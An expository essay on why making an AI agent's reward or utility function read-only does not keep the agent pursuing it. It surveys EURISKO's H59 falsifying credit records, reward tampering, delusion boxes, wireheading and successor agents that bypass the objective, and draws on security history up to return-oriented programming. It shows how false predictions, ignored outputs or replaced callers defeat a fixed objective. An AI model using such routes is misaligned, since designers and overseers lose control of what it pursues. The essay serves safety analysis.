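# Protecting a fixed objective when an AI agent can rewrite the code that calls it

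## What a fixed objective component is, and what protecting it requires

An AI agent is a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Many designs put the goal in a separate part of the program, called an objective component. This may be a reward function that turns outcomes into numbers, a utility function that ranks possible futures, or a grader that marks finished work. Designers often fix the component, which means the agent can run it but cannot edit it. An agent that writes software may still be able to edit much of the other code, including the code that decides when the component runs, what it receives and what happens to the number it returns. Two fields are relevant to whether the goal still guides the agent after such edits. Theorists of self-modifying agents study whether an agent would have any reason to escape its own goal, and computer-security researchers study how a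 small trusted part of a program can keep control over a large untrusted part.

### EURISKO and heuristic H59

The difficulty arose in practice more than forty years ago. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name, built at Stanford University, that searched for new ideas in whatever field it worked on and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide such a search. EURISKO stored its knowledge in records with named slots. One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the thing had proved. In a war game about fleets of spaceships, for instance, the Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100 because a ship could carry enough armour to make such guns useless. Another slot named the record's creator, which could be a person or the heuristic that had produced it. Heuristics were also stored as records, so each had a Worth, and other things being equal the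 program used those with a high Worth first.

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced for itself, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first understand what it was doing so well. Through close monitoring, he found that whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 did not need to edit the scoring rule, which still worked as designed but relied on a record that H59 had falsified.

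This was hard to stop because the heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code. As Lenat put it, "they would have access to any safeguards we might try to implement". The eventual fix was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

The remedy, at least as published, has a gap. EURISKO ran in a loop, selecting a task, executing it, and then conducting a post-mortem. Lenat stored that loop as a record in the knowledge base so that the program could rewrite its own control code. The attempts always ended in bugs, which Lenat blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming. The paper describes the protected layer in a single sentence and does not say whether any part of the loop moved into it. If none did, EURISKO could not change the safeguard but could in principle have rewritten the code that called it, and only its limited programming ability prevented this.

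Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on conversations with Lenat, tells nearly the same story, in which the heuristic looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots. Both accounts go back to Lenat, so the later one adds little as evidence. It is also unclear how far EURISKO was judging itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, repeats a 1987 criticism by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that the program depended heavily on its user to evaluate results and prune bad heuristics. Lenat's own paper supports this. He went through the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, weeding and rewarding, and put his share of the credit for the winning war-game fleet at 60 per cent. A person looking at the scores from outside also caught H59.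 It may yet be possible to check the episode, since White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding the long-lost code in a public archive in November 2023, and another enthusiast has since run it almost unchanged.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes heuristics like H59 as parasites that captured "the very criterion that scored them". That is slightly too strong for H59, which corrupted the record but left the criterion intact. A designer who is told that the criterion was captured will try to protect the criterion rather than the record. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports a similar recent case from a user of AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models rewrite programs. The user said that the system had made a new class of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

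### A toy program

A few terms from ordinary programming make the problem exact, and a toy program can carry them. Imagine the controller of a heater in a small greenhouse. It has four parts. A sensor reader returns the current temperature. A predictor takes a temperature and an action and returns the temperature to expect an hour later. A scoring function takes a temperature and returns minus its distance from 20 degrees, so that 20 scores 0 and 13 scores −7. An action chooser puts them together:

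```
choose:
    t = read_sensor()
    a = score(predict(t, heat))
    b = score(predict(t, wait))
    if a > b then heat, else wait
```

Suppose the sensor reads 14 degrees, and the predictor returns 19 for heating and 13 for waiting. The scoring function gives these −1 and −7, so the heater goes on. The scoring function is the objective component. It sits in read-only storage, so the machine can read and run it but not overwrite it. The agent may rewrite the other three parts.

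Each part is a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Calling a function means running it on particular inputs. When it finishes, execution resumes in the code that called it. In the usual programming sense, the scoring function has one caller, the chooser. For protection, it is more useful to count as a caller any code that runs the objective component, supplies its inputs or uses its output. The sensor reader and the predictor are then callers too, because they produce the number that reaches the scoring function.

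Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run, including which function calls which. In a control-flow graph, the boxes are stretches of code that run straight through, and the arrows are all the transfers between them that the program is meant to make. The greenhouse program's graph has twelve arrows: five calls from the chooser (one to the sensor reader, two to the predictor, two to the scoring function), five returns, and two branches from the last line, one to heating and one to waiting.

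Every path on this map that ends in heating or waiting goes through the scoring function twice. In compiler terminology, box A dominates box B if every path from the start of the program to B goes through A. Here the calls to the scoring function dominate the switch on the heater. A designer who says that the objective governs the agent wants this property.

Unfortunately it is a property of the map, and the map is only a picture of the code. If the agent replaces the chooser's lines with one line that always heats, the new program has a new map, with no arrow to the scoring function anywhere on it. The scoring function has not changed by a single character. (Control-flow integrity, or CFI, is a family of techniques that hold a running program to a map fixed in advance.)

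### Utility functions, rewards and grades

In the greenhouse program, the agent runs its own objective. While planning, it uses the scoring function to score its predictions. A component used this way is a utility function. Much of machine learning works differently, including reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. That signal comes from outside the agent after it has acted, and a training procedure uses it to adjust the agent. If the greenhouse's scoring function were moved out of the chooser and a separate training program ran it an hour later on the real thermometer reading, the score would be a reward. If nobody trained on the score and it only went into a report on the agent's performance, it would be a grade. Test suites that check AI-written programs produce grades.

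This difference determines whose code calls the component. The agent's own code calls a utility function, so an agent that rewrites itself is already rewriting the callers. A training or testing program calls a reward function or a grader, so the agent must first reach that code through files on the same machine, the sensor, or the place where the result is stored. Language models have done this in both experiments and ordinary training runs. A reward function also need not run again once training stops. From then on, the agent pursues whatever training has led it to pursue, and keeping the reward function intact will not change that.

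The standard theory of reinforcement learning places the reward computation outside the agent's control by definition. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes the reward computation, which defines the agent's task and therefore "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know everything about how the reward works. The mathematics can assume this separation, but it may not hold on a real computer.

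Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) drop the stipulation in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that in practice the implemented reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and that an agent that seeks reward may have an incentive to interfere with the program's source code or output. They call this reward function tampering. Input tampering is interference with the information the function receives about the state of the world. They classify both as reward tampering, which they distinguish from gaming, where an agent gets a high score from a badly specified reward that the machine has computed correctly.

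EURISKO illustrates both gaming and tampering. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and made no difference. This was gaming, because the rules operated as written and the program exploited a loophole in them. H59 was tampering, and closer to the input kind, because it falsified the record of who had discovered what.

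Read-only storage prevents changes to the scoring function's source code, but it doesn't protect the function's inputs or output, which pass through code that the agent can edit.

### Anderson's three requirements

A similar problem arose in computer security a decade before Lenat's paper. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what a panel of specialists thought this would require. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", an authorized user who writes a program to subvert the operating system from within. An agent with permission to edit its own code is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

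The panel's proposal centred on the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to reach some data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson calls the hardware and software that put this idea into practice the reference validation mechanism, and lays down three requirements for it:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
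2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson considered the need for tamper-proofing obvious. The check must always be invoked because any programs that run with it suspended become part of the security apparatus, and must then be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse themselves. The mechanism must be small because somebody has to establish that it works correctly in all cases and is always invoked. Otherwise, there is no basis for certifying the system.

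Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the user's program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the bounds check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. The machine failed because of the code around the bounds register, which itself worked whenever it was in use.

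Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the demand for constant invocation its best-known form, the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder are suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also argue for keeping the protection mechanism small. A mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, because hardly anybody tries the path. Finding it takes line-by-line inspection, which is only feasible on something small.

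These tests are still used, now to assess the defences around AI agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) uses Anderson's criteria to audit such defences and to explain why those placed inside the agent fail. It cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel, as proof that a real system can meet the verifiability requirement. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a reference monitor for agents' actions that was designed to meet the requirements, but acknowledges that it falls short. The monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and the only part simple enough to verify is a matcher that works on the surface form of a command, so an adversary can evade it.

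### The greenhouse program against the requirements

If the greenhouse's scoring function takes the place of the reference validation mechanism, read-only storage makes it tamper-proof, provided that something keeps the storage read-only. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the same problem for a hardware register that limits which memory a program can reach. If any program could load the register with any value, there would be no protection, so the processor has a special bit that determines who may load it. The bit needs protection too, so a user's program can switch it on only with an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point. The chain of protections ends there, in hardware. If the greenhouse's storage is protected equally well, no action of the agent can alter the formula.

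Read-only storage does not ensure that the function is always invoked. It restricts writes to the function, but whether the function is called depends on the chooser, which the agent can edit. The one-line chooser that always heats never calls the function. A subtler failure occurs when a chooser keeps this morning's two scores and uses them all afternoon, so that it has called the function, but not for the choice it is now making. This kind of failure made Saltzer and Schroeder suspicious of remembered results.

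Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small so that somebody could verify that it works correctly and is always invoked. The scoring function is a single line of arithmetic, but reading that line can't show that it is always invoked. That requires reading the chooser as well. Under Anderson's rule about programs that run without the check, the chooser is then part of the protective apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. It is neither, because the agent can rewrite it, and an analysis of one version may not apply to a later one.

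The scoring function also cannot check whether its inputs are genuine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) notes that on most systems of the time, an operating-system service routine could not determine who had called it, and so could not judge whether the values it received were valid. Similarly, the scoring function receives the number 19 but not the thermometer, the predictor's reasoning or the identity of the code that sent the number, so it returns −1 whether the 19 is genuine or invented.

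Read-only storage therefore meets only one of the three requirements, that the component be tamper-proof. As far as the published description shows, the same is true of Lenat's protected layer, which was code that the rest of the system could not modify. Preventing edits is still a precondition for everything else, because an agent that can edit its scoring formula needs no other way around it. But people are often more reassured than they should be by the statement that "the agent cannot modify its reward function."

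### Guarding and steering

An objective component differs in one respect from anything Anderson had in mind. A reference monitor guards access to something else. Saltzer and Schroeder picture an impenetrable wall around the thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In their simplest example, the guard is hardware placed between the processor and the memory. Complete mediation is effective because a program that avoids the guard can't reach what is behind the wall, and so gains nothing.

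The scoring function doesn't control access to anything the chooser needs. The heater will switch on whether or not a score has been computed, so guarding the scoring function would not stop the agent from acting without it.

Guards and objectives also give different kinds of answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor for language-model agents that answers every request with one of two values, Allowed or Denied. Two values are enough for a guard, but an objective has to measure how good each option is compared with the others, and the agent then has to act on the comparison. Turning the objective into a guard can exclude the worst outcomes, which may be well worth doing, but it does not make the agent pursue the best ones. Suppose the heater refuses any command whose predicted outcome scores below −8. In the example above, both heating (−1) and waiting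 (−7) would pass, so a chooser that always waited would break no rule and would leave the tomatoes at 13 degrees all afternoon.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the aim of security as a negative requirement, that no unauthorised use should ever occur, and they warn that negative requirements are hard to prove because one has to have anticipated every possible threat. An objective component is hard to protect for the same reason, since nobody unauthorised may alter it or its inputs, but it must also meet a positive requirement, that the score should determine what the agent does. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a protection mechanism refuse whenever it is in doubt, since someone soon notices a mistaken refusal. An objective has no such default. If the chooser stops using the score, no request fails, no alarm sounds, and the heater still responds to commands as before.

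## How callers can defeat an objective they cannot change

Modern processors have the kind of protection the greenhouse's scoring function needs. They run code at different privilege levels, often called rings. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in ring 3, and the hardware stops ring 3 code from overwriting anything that belongs to ring 0. A designer could put an AI agent's utility function in ring 0 and leave everything else, including any code the agent may want to improve, in ring 3. An argument from the AI-safety debates of the early 2010s shows that this would not be enough even if the hardware never failed.

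### The privilege-level argument

Call the protected utility function U. The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent takes whichever action gets the highest score from U.
2. U scores predicted consequences, and ring 3 code supplies the predictions.
3. U receives only the prediction and has no way to compare it with the world.
4. Somebody, perhaps the agent itself, can rewrite the ring 3 code.

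Let Q be any other goal. Rewritten prediction code can first predict accurately where each action would lead and find the action that is best for Q. It then passes U false predictions, in which that action leads to an outcome U scores highly and every other action leads to one U scores as bad or neutral. U ranks these predictions correctly, so the action that is best for Q ranks highest, and by the first premise the agent takes it. The agent now maximises Q, even though U is unchanged.

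A planning agent looks for the action *a* that maximizes *u*(*w*(*a*)), where *w* is its model of the world and *u* is its utility function. Protecting *u* does not fix the value of this expression, because *w* can still change.

Suppose the greenhouse has a third action, opening a roof vent, so the chooser compares three scores. The sensor still reads 14 degrees, and the scoring function, U, has a target of 20 degrees. Let Q be the goal of keeping the greenhouse as cold as possible, with each outcome scored as minus its temperature.

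| Action | Honest prediction | U | Q | Prediction passed to U | Score U returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 19 | −1 | −19 | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | 13 | −7 | −13 | 10 | −10 |
| Vent | 9 | −11 | −9 | 20 | 0 |

With accurate predictions, the chooser would turn on the heater. With the rewritten predictor, it opens the vent, and an hour later the greenhouse is at 9 degrees, the worst of the three outcomes as measured by U. The scoring function correctly scored the numbers it received. The chooser is also unchanged, and it called the scoring function for every action and chose the one with the best score.

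The rewritten predictor still contains an accurate predictor, which it needs to find the best action for Q. The agent is therefore as capable as before, but it pursues a different goal. Somebody would probably notice a predictor that was merely broken, because it would make the agent incompetent.

The argument concerns what the protection guarantees and does not show that an agent would want to make such an edit. An agent that judged the edit by U, using honest predictions, would reject it, and designs known as current-reward-function optimisation rely on this. But an outsider or a self-improvement that went wrong could also introduce the edit, and ring 0 would not stop it in either case.

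Moving the predictor into ring 0 too would soon make the protected part far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse it completely, because prediction, planning and deciding what to say make up most of an intelligent agent. It would also freeze the code that most needs to improve. A rule that lets good edits through and blocks bad ones is hard to state. A huge jump in utility after a change to the sensor code suggests invented readings, so a designer could forbid such changes, but replacing a bad plan with an excellent one also produces a huge jump. Another suggestion was to reserve ring 0 for a small, reliable routine that blocks dangerous self-modifications, but nobody in the debate could say what the routine would contain, so there were no grounds for believing it would be small.

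### Testing the predictor on known cases

A more specific reply is to have the utility function check the predictor. The designer stores some cases with known answers, such as heating from 10 degrees, which gives 15, and waiting at 18, which gives 17. If the predictor gets any of them wrong, the utility function returns a terrible score for everything, so no false prediction can raise the score.

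This constrains the predictor only on the stored cases. Whoever rewrites it can find out what those cases are, leave its answers to them unchanged, and falsify the others. Adding cases reduces the opportunity for falsification, but they take time to run and restrict how the predictor can change. The stored cases may also be open to tampering. A designer could perhaps test every temperature in the greenhouse, but a predictor for the wider world faces endlessly many situations, and the most important ones may never have occurred before.

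### Objectives that never run and outputs that count for nothing

Other code can make a fixed objective ineffective in five ways. The objective may never run, it may receive false inputs such as false predictions, the system may ignore its output, different code may replace its caller, or the agent may build a successor without the objective.

Everitt and colleagues give an example relevant to the first of these, in which an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. They point out that a reward function that takes in the agent's whole history and penalises any sign of misconduct would not, in general, deter this, because its penalties no longer affect the agent once a new function is in place. Keeping the original function in read-only storage would not help, because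 it would remain intact but nothing would call it.

An ignored output is a different matter, because the objective may run on true inputs and return the right answer. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A chess machine's utility is the number of games it wins, and it keeps the running total in a counter in memory. The machine could simply increase the counter. Whatever code decides who has won a game would be intact, and its verdicts would no longer determine the total. (Omohundro thought that a machine with a correct idea of winning would refuse to do this, for reasons close to Hibbard's below.)

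Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its score directly. They also cite experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Yampolskiy adds that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Researchers call this wireheading, after the wire to the electrode, and use the same word for machines that obtain reward without doing what the reward was for. The electrode directly supplied the signal that food would normally have produced, while the rats could still tell food from an empty dish as well as before.

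### False inputs and the delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) is the best-known treatment of false inputs. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. It then adds a "delusion box" to the environment, between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box transforms the world's observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

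A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Not using it is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get perfect reward in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one, and further exploration can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1.

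Ring and Orseau ran the same analysis on three other agents. A goal-seeking agent, which gains utility from observations showing it has reached a goal, programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by correctly predicting its next observation, programs the box to produce predictable observations. Both replace their view of the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent only needs to falsify its reward and can still see everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about the world and cannot learn which world lies behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau concluded that this design may suit general intelligence best, but it is of limited help to anyone who wants an agent to do a particular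 task, such as keeping tomatoes warm.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. But their assumptions favour the designer in one important respect, because the agents in this part of the analysis cannot modify their own utility functions, planning code or learning rules. They note that even the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility, would use the box. Unlike the agent in the greenhouse example, which false predictions turned to another goal, these agents keep their goal and pursue it competently. But the goal depends on observations, which the agents control.

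Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. An agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area, and it can see only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. But it navigates by the same view, so the fake diamonds also hide what is really there. Everitt and colleagues observe that this drawback disappears if the reward function has its own sensor, because the agent can then falsify the function's input without blinding itself. A designer who gives the objective its own input channel, hoping to make it more independent, may therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper with that channel.

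### Replaced callers and successors

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's program. Each action includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and the environment returns the program that will run. The case they analyse most closely has only two candidates, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and proposes itself as its successor. The simpleton does not consult a utility function and will not restore the original agent, so a single replacement can permanently end the objective's influence.

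A reinforcement-learning agent has a strong reason to stop the simpleton from taking over, because it can use the delusion box to get full reward only while its original program keeps running. Ring and Orseau argue that its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The reinforcement-learning agent therefore protects its caller very well but does none of the work its designers wanted, so an intact program is poor evidence that an agent is pursuing its intended goal.

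Guarding both the objective and its caller leaves the successor objection. Read-only memory stops an agent from altering the code it holds, but the agent can read that code. It could copy the code into ordinary memory, change the copy and run it on other hardware. If it cannot read its own code, it could write a new agent from scratch. In the greenhouse, the controller might start a second controller on another computer and let that one work the heater. The first machine would pass any inspection. (Even without a second computer, unchanging code that reads changeable data can act as an interpreter for new programs, a close relative of the technique called return-oriented programming.)

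A possible countermeasure is to make the protected component indispensable, so that the agent stops working without it. The weakness is that the agent can depend on the component's work without depending on its goal. In one thought experiment, a brilliant person has a metal box in the brain that enforces obedience and also controls breathing and heartbeat. Removing the box would be fatal, but somebody who understood it completely could build a replacement that controlled breathing and heartbeat without enforcing obedience.

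How much the objection matters depends on what the agent can build. An agent that cannot produce anything as capable as itself loses a lot by handing over to a successor. Starting other programs takes much less ability. An agent that writes software does this as part of its ordinary work, and any of those programs may act without consulting the objective. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, says that an agent searching for good plans may start other optimisers as subroutines, intentionally or not, and that these cause trouble if they become powerful and have different goals. The agent must then avoid creating them, or keep them weak, contained or aligned with its own goals.

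### Hidden, encrypted and hardwired reward functions

Yampolskiy reviewed proposed remedies for wireheading, starting with what he calls an inaccessible reward function, one that the designer has hidden, encrypted or hardwired. He counts Lenat's fix for EURISKO as an example and finds a rough parallel in biology. People and animals cannot directly access their own DNA or neurons, and some regions of the human genome have hardly changed during evolution. He expects this approach to work for early systems and for any agent less intelligent than a human, but to backfire with a superintelligent one, for three reasons. An agent without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access. A superintelligent agent would probably break the security or reach the function through a third party. If it realised that its designers had deliberately restricted its access, it might try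 to influence them by any means necessary.

The second objection is the strongest, and Everitt and colleagues share it. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. The first objection depends on whether improving an agent ever requires changing its goal, and Yampolskiy gives no example of this. The third assumes that the agent has somehow acquired a motive to resist its designers.

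All three are about whether the agent can get at the function. An agent that never does can still defeat the function through its callers, and Yampolskiy himself notes that a machine could instead modify its sensors, memory, program or model of the world. Encryption does little to prevent this because, even if it hides the formula, the callers must still be able to submit inputs and receive scores. Everitt and colleagues describe a reward function as something one can query at will.

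Two other proposals in the review have similar weaknesses. One would let the agent edit its reward function but restore the original after a short time. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could make one temporary edit after another, with the same result as a permanent edit. The other would give the agent a "revulsion" against editing the function, and he expects this to have the same shortcomings as making the function inaccessible.

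### Utility over a learned model

The delusion box works because each agent's utility depends on what it observes. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes making utility depend instead on the state of the world as the agent understands it. His own motives seem to work like this. He can't see his dogs as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and infers that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs rather than the sight of them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

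The calculation has two steps. The agent first uses its history *h* of actions and observations to find the most probable model *q* of its environment. It then considers the possible sequences *z* of hidden states in that model, and averages the utility of each according to its probability:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where the sum runs over every *z*. Observations are now evidence about the thing that matters, and the agent gains nothing by forging them.

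Hibbard works through two small examples. In the simpler one, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's current position and 0 otherwise. It can watch the switch, or it can overwrite its own view with anything it likes, which is Hibbard's version of the delusion box. An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its view has to guess and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its view alone. In the other example, the agent must infer a hidden variable from two it can see, and it again leaves its view alone. In both, the agent does better when its estimates of the world are more accurate, which requires real observations.

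Hibbard's proposal is a good answer to Ring and Orseau, whose results concern utility functions defined on observations. It is also more general than the knowledge-seeking agent, because a designer can in principle choose what the utility function refers to. Hibbard acknowledges its limits. He gives two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents, and an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer has a reason to observe it. He also proves that an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and Ring and Orseau allow both in the second half of their paper.

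The larger assumption concerns the model, which the agent has to learn, so the designer must write the utility function before knowing what the model will look like. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and for the agent to find whatever in its model fits. The description may fit nothing, or several things. Yampolskiy's review includes a related danger called an ontological crisis, in which new knowledge leads an agent to reorganise its model of the world and its old reward function no longer applies. He adds that a clever agent might do this on purpose to disable part of its reward function.

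A year later, in the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, but it does not cover the rewritten greenhouse predictor, which has an accurate forecast and does not pass it to U. Hibbard's design gives an agent no reason to deceive itself if its model reports forecasts accurately to U, but it does not ensure that the model keeps doing so. It also makes the objective depend even more heavily on code outside the protected part.

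More broadly, Yampolskiy doubts any safeguard that relies on the agent to foresee the effects of changing itself, and he is right that such a safeguard can be no more reliable than the agent's predictions. He argues that if an agent predicts these effects with 99 per cent accuracy, one in a hundred of its decisions about self-modification will be wrong, so a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. This overstates the risk because it treats every decision as one about self-modification, and an agent that seldom considered such changes would rarely make these mistakes.

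Even a change meant only to improve the agent's predictive model can make a fixed reward function encourage the wrong behaviour. Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's proposal as a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. Their example is an agent that is 90 per cent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function written for the first format would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although the world has not changed and nobody has tampered with anything. A reward function in read-only storage cannot be updated to match the new model, so the format must stay the same.

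## Code reuse: new behaviour from unchanged code

A designer might respond to the attacks described so far by making all of the agent's code read-only, including the callers. The agent could then no longer improve itself, and the greenhouse program might still do things it was not written to do. Makers of operating systems took nearly this step for ordinary software in the early 2000s, but attackers could still change the order in which existing code ran to make programs do things that nobody had written them to do.

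### Return addresses

The greenhouse's chooser calls the scoring function twice. The program must continue to the prediction for waiting after the first call, and to the comparison after the second. The scoring function's code is the same both times, so the place to resume must be stored elsewhere. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) describes how processors handle this. A call instruction writes the address of the instruction after it onto the stack, an area of memory that holds a program's temporary values. When the function finishes, its return instruction takes that address off the stack and the processor continues from there. Compilers produce calls and returns in matching pairs, but hardware usually does not enforce the pairing, so the processor goes to whatever address it finds on the stack.

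Return addresses are therefore data, and they have to sit in writable memory because they change with every call. Suppose a bug lets somebody replace the second return address with the address of the instruction that turns on the heater. The scoring function computes its score correctly and returns, and the heater goes on without any comparison. The scoring function's own return instruction, which is in read-only storage and works as designed, makes this jump.

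### Writable or executable, but never both

The classic bug of this kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a space too small for it and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it, which on the stack may include a return address. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, splits the attacker's job into diverting the program from its normal course and then making it do what the attacker wants. Traditionally, a single input did both. It contained the attacker's machine code and overwrote a return address with the location of that code. The processor ran the input as code because nothing marked it as data.

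Defenders concentrated on stopping injected code from running. In *Non-executable stack*, Solar Designer (1997) announced a patch that stopped Linux from running code stored on the stack. PaX, a later Linux project, aimed to stop injected code anywhere in a program's memory. The resulting rule, usually called W⊕X ("write" exclusive-or "execute"), is that any region of memory may be writable or executable but never both. This prevents an attacker from running code injected as data or overwriting the program's existing code. OpenBSD adopted the rule, Intel and AMD added support to their processors, and Microsoft built it into Windows XP.

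Most defenders sensibly tried to keep harmful code out, because nobody can reliably predict whether a particular run of a program will do harm. This approach assumes that a system that admits no malicious code will perform no malicious computation, an assumption that Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues call "flawed, but pervasive" in *Return-Oriented Programming*.

W⊕X achieved its narrow goal of stopping attackers from running new machine code. *WarGames in memory* (2013) describes code injection as no longer a problem, thanks to non-executable memory. PaX's design document distinguishes three things an attacker might do: run new code, run existing code out of its original order, or run existing code in its original order on data of the attacker's choosing. The memory rule addressed only the first. When a critic pointed out that an attacker could feed a script to an interpreter already on the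 machine, PaX's developer, pageexec (2004), replied on the Dailydave mailing list that the guarantee covered machine code and that a script was "new data that drives already existing code". pageexec agreed that this was a real hazard but said there was almost nothing anyone could do about it.

### Return-to-libc

Solar Designer, who wrote the stack patch, also published a way to bypass it in 1997. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes functions for starting other programs and making other requests of the operating system. An attacker who can overwrite a return address can point it at one of these functions and place suitable arguments beside it on the stack. The processor then runs a legitimate function from executable memory, which W⊕X allows. Later attackers learned to run several functions in a row.

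As a partial countermeasure, the patch also moved shared libraries to addresses that contain a zero byte, because many overflows pass through text-handling code that stops copying at a zero byte. The Openwall project, which distributes the patch, still describes it as "by no means a complete solution".

W⊕X spread anyway, and Shacham gives two reasons why people thought return-to-libc was a much weaker attack than code injection. An attacker could call one function after another but could not branch or loop the way a real program does. The attacker could also call only the functions in the library, so its maintainers could perhaps remove the dangerous ones.

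### Return-oriented programming

Shacham showed that both reasons were wrong. His attack uses fragments of existing code, often only two or three instructions long, and calls no functions. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, which sends the processor to the next address on the stack. An attacker who controls the stack can therefore write a list of addresses there, and the processor will run the corresponding fragments in order. The list is in effect a program, but it can sit in non-executable memory because the processor only reads it, and every instruction the processor executes comes from approved code.

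Attackers had used such fragments before, mostly to link function calls. Shacham showed that the fragments in one ordinary copy of libc were enough to move data, do arithmetic, branch on conditions and call the operating system. Together these are Turing-complete, which means they can express any computation a general-purpose computer can perform, given enough memory. A defender therefore cannot work out the limits of an attack by listing what the program's functions do. Removing functions does not help either, since the attacker can reproduce their behaviour with other fragments.

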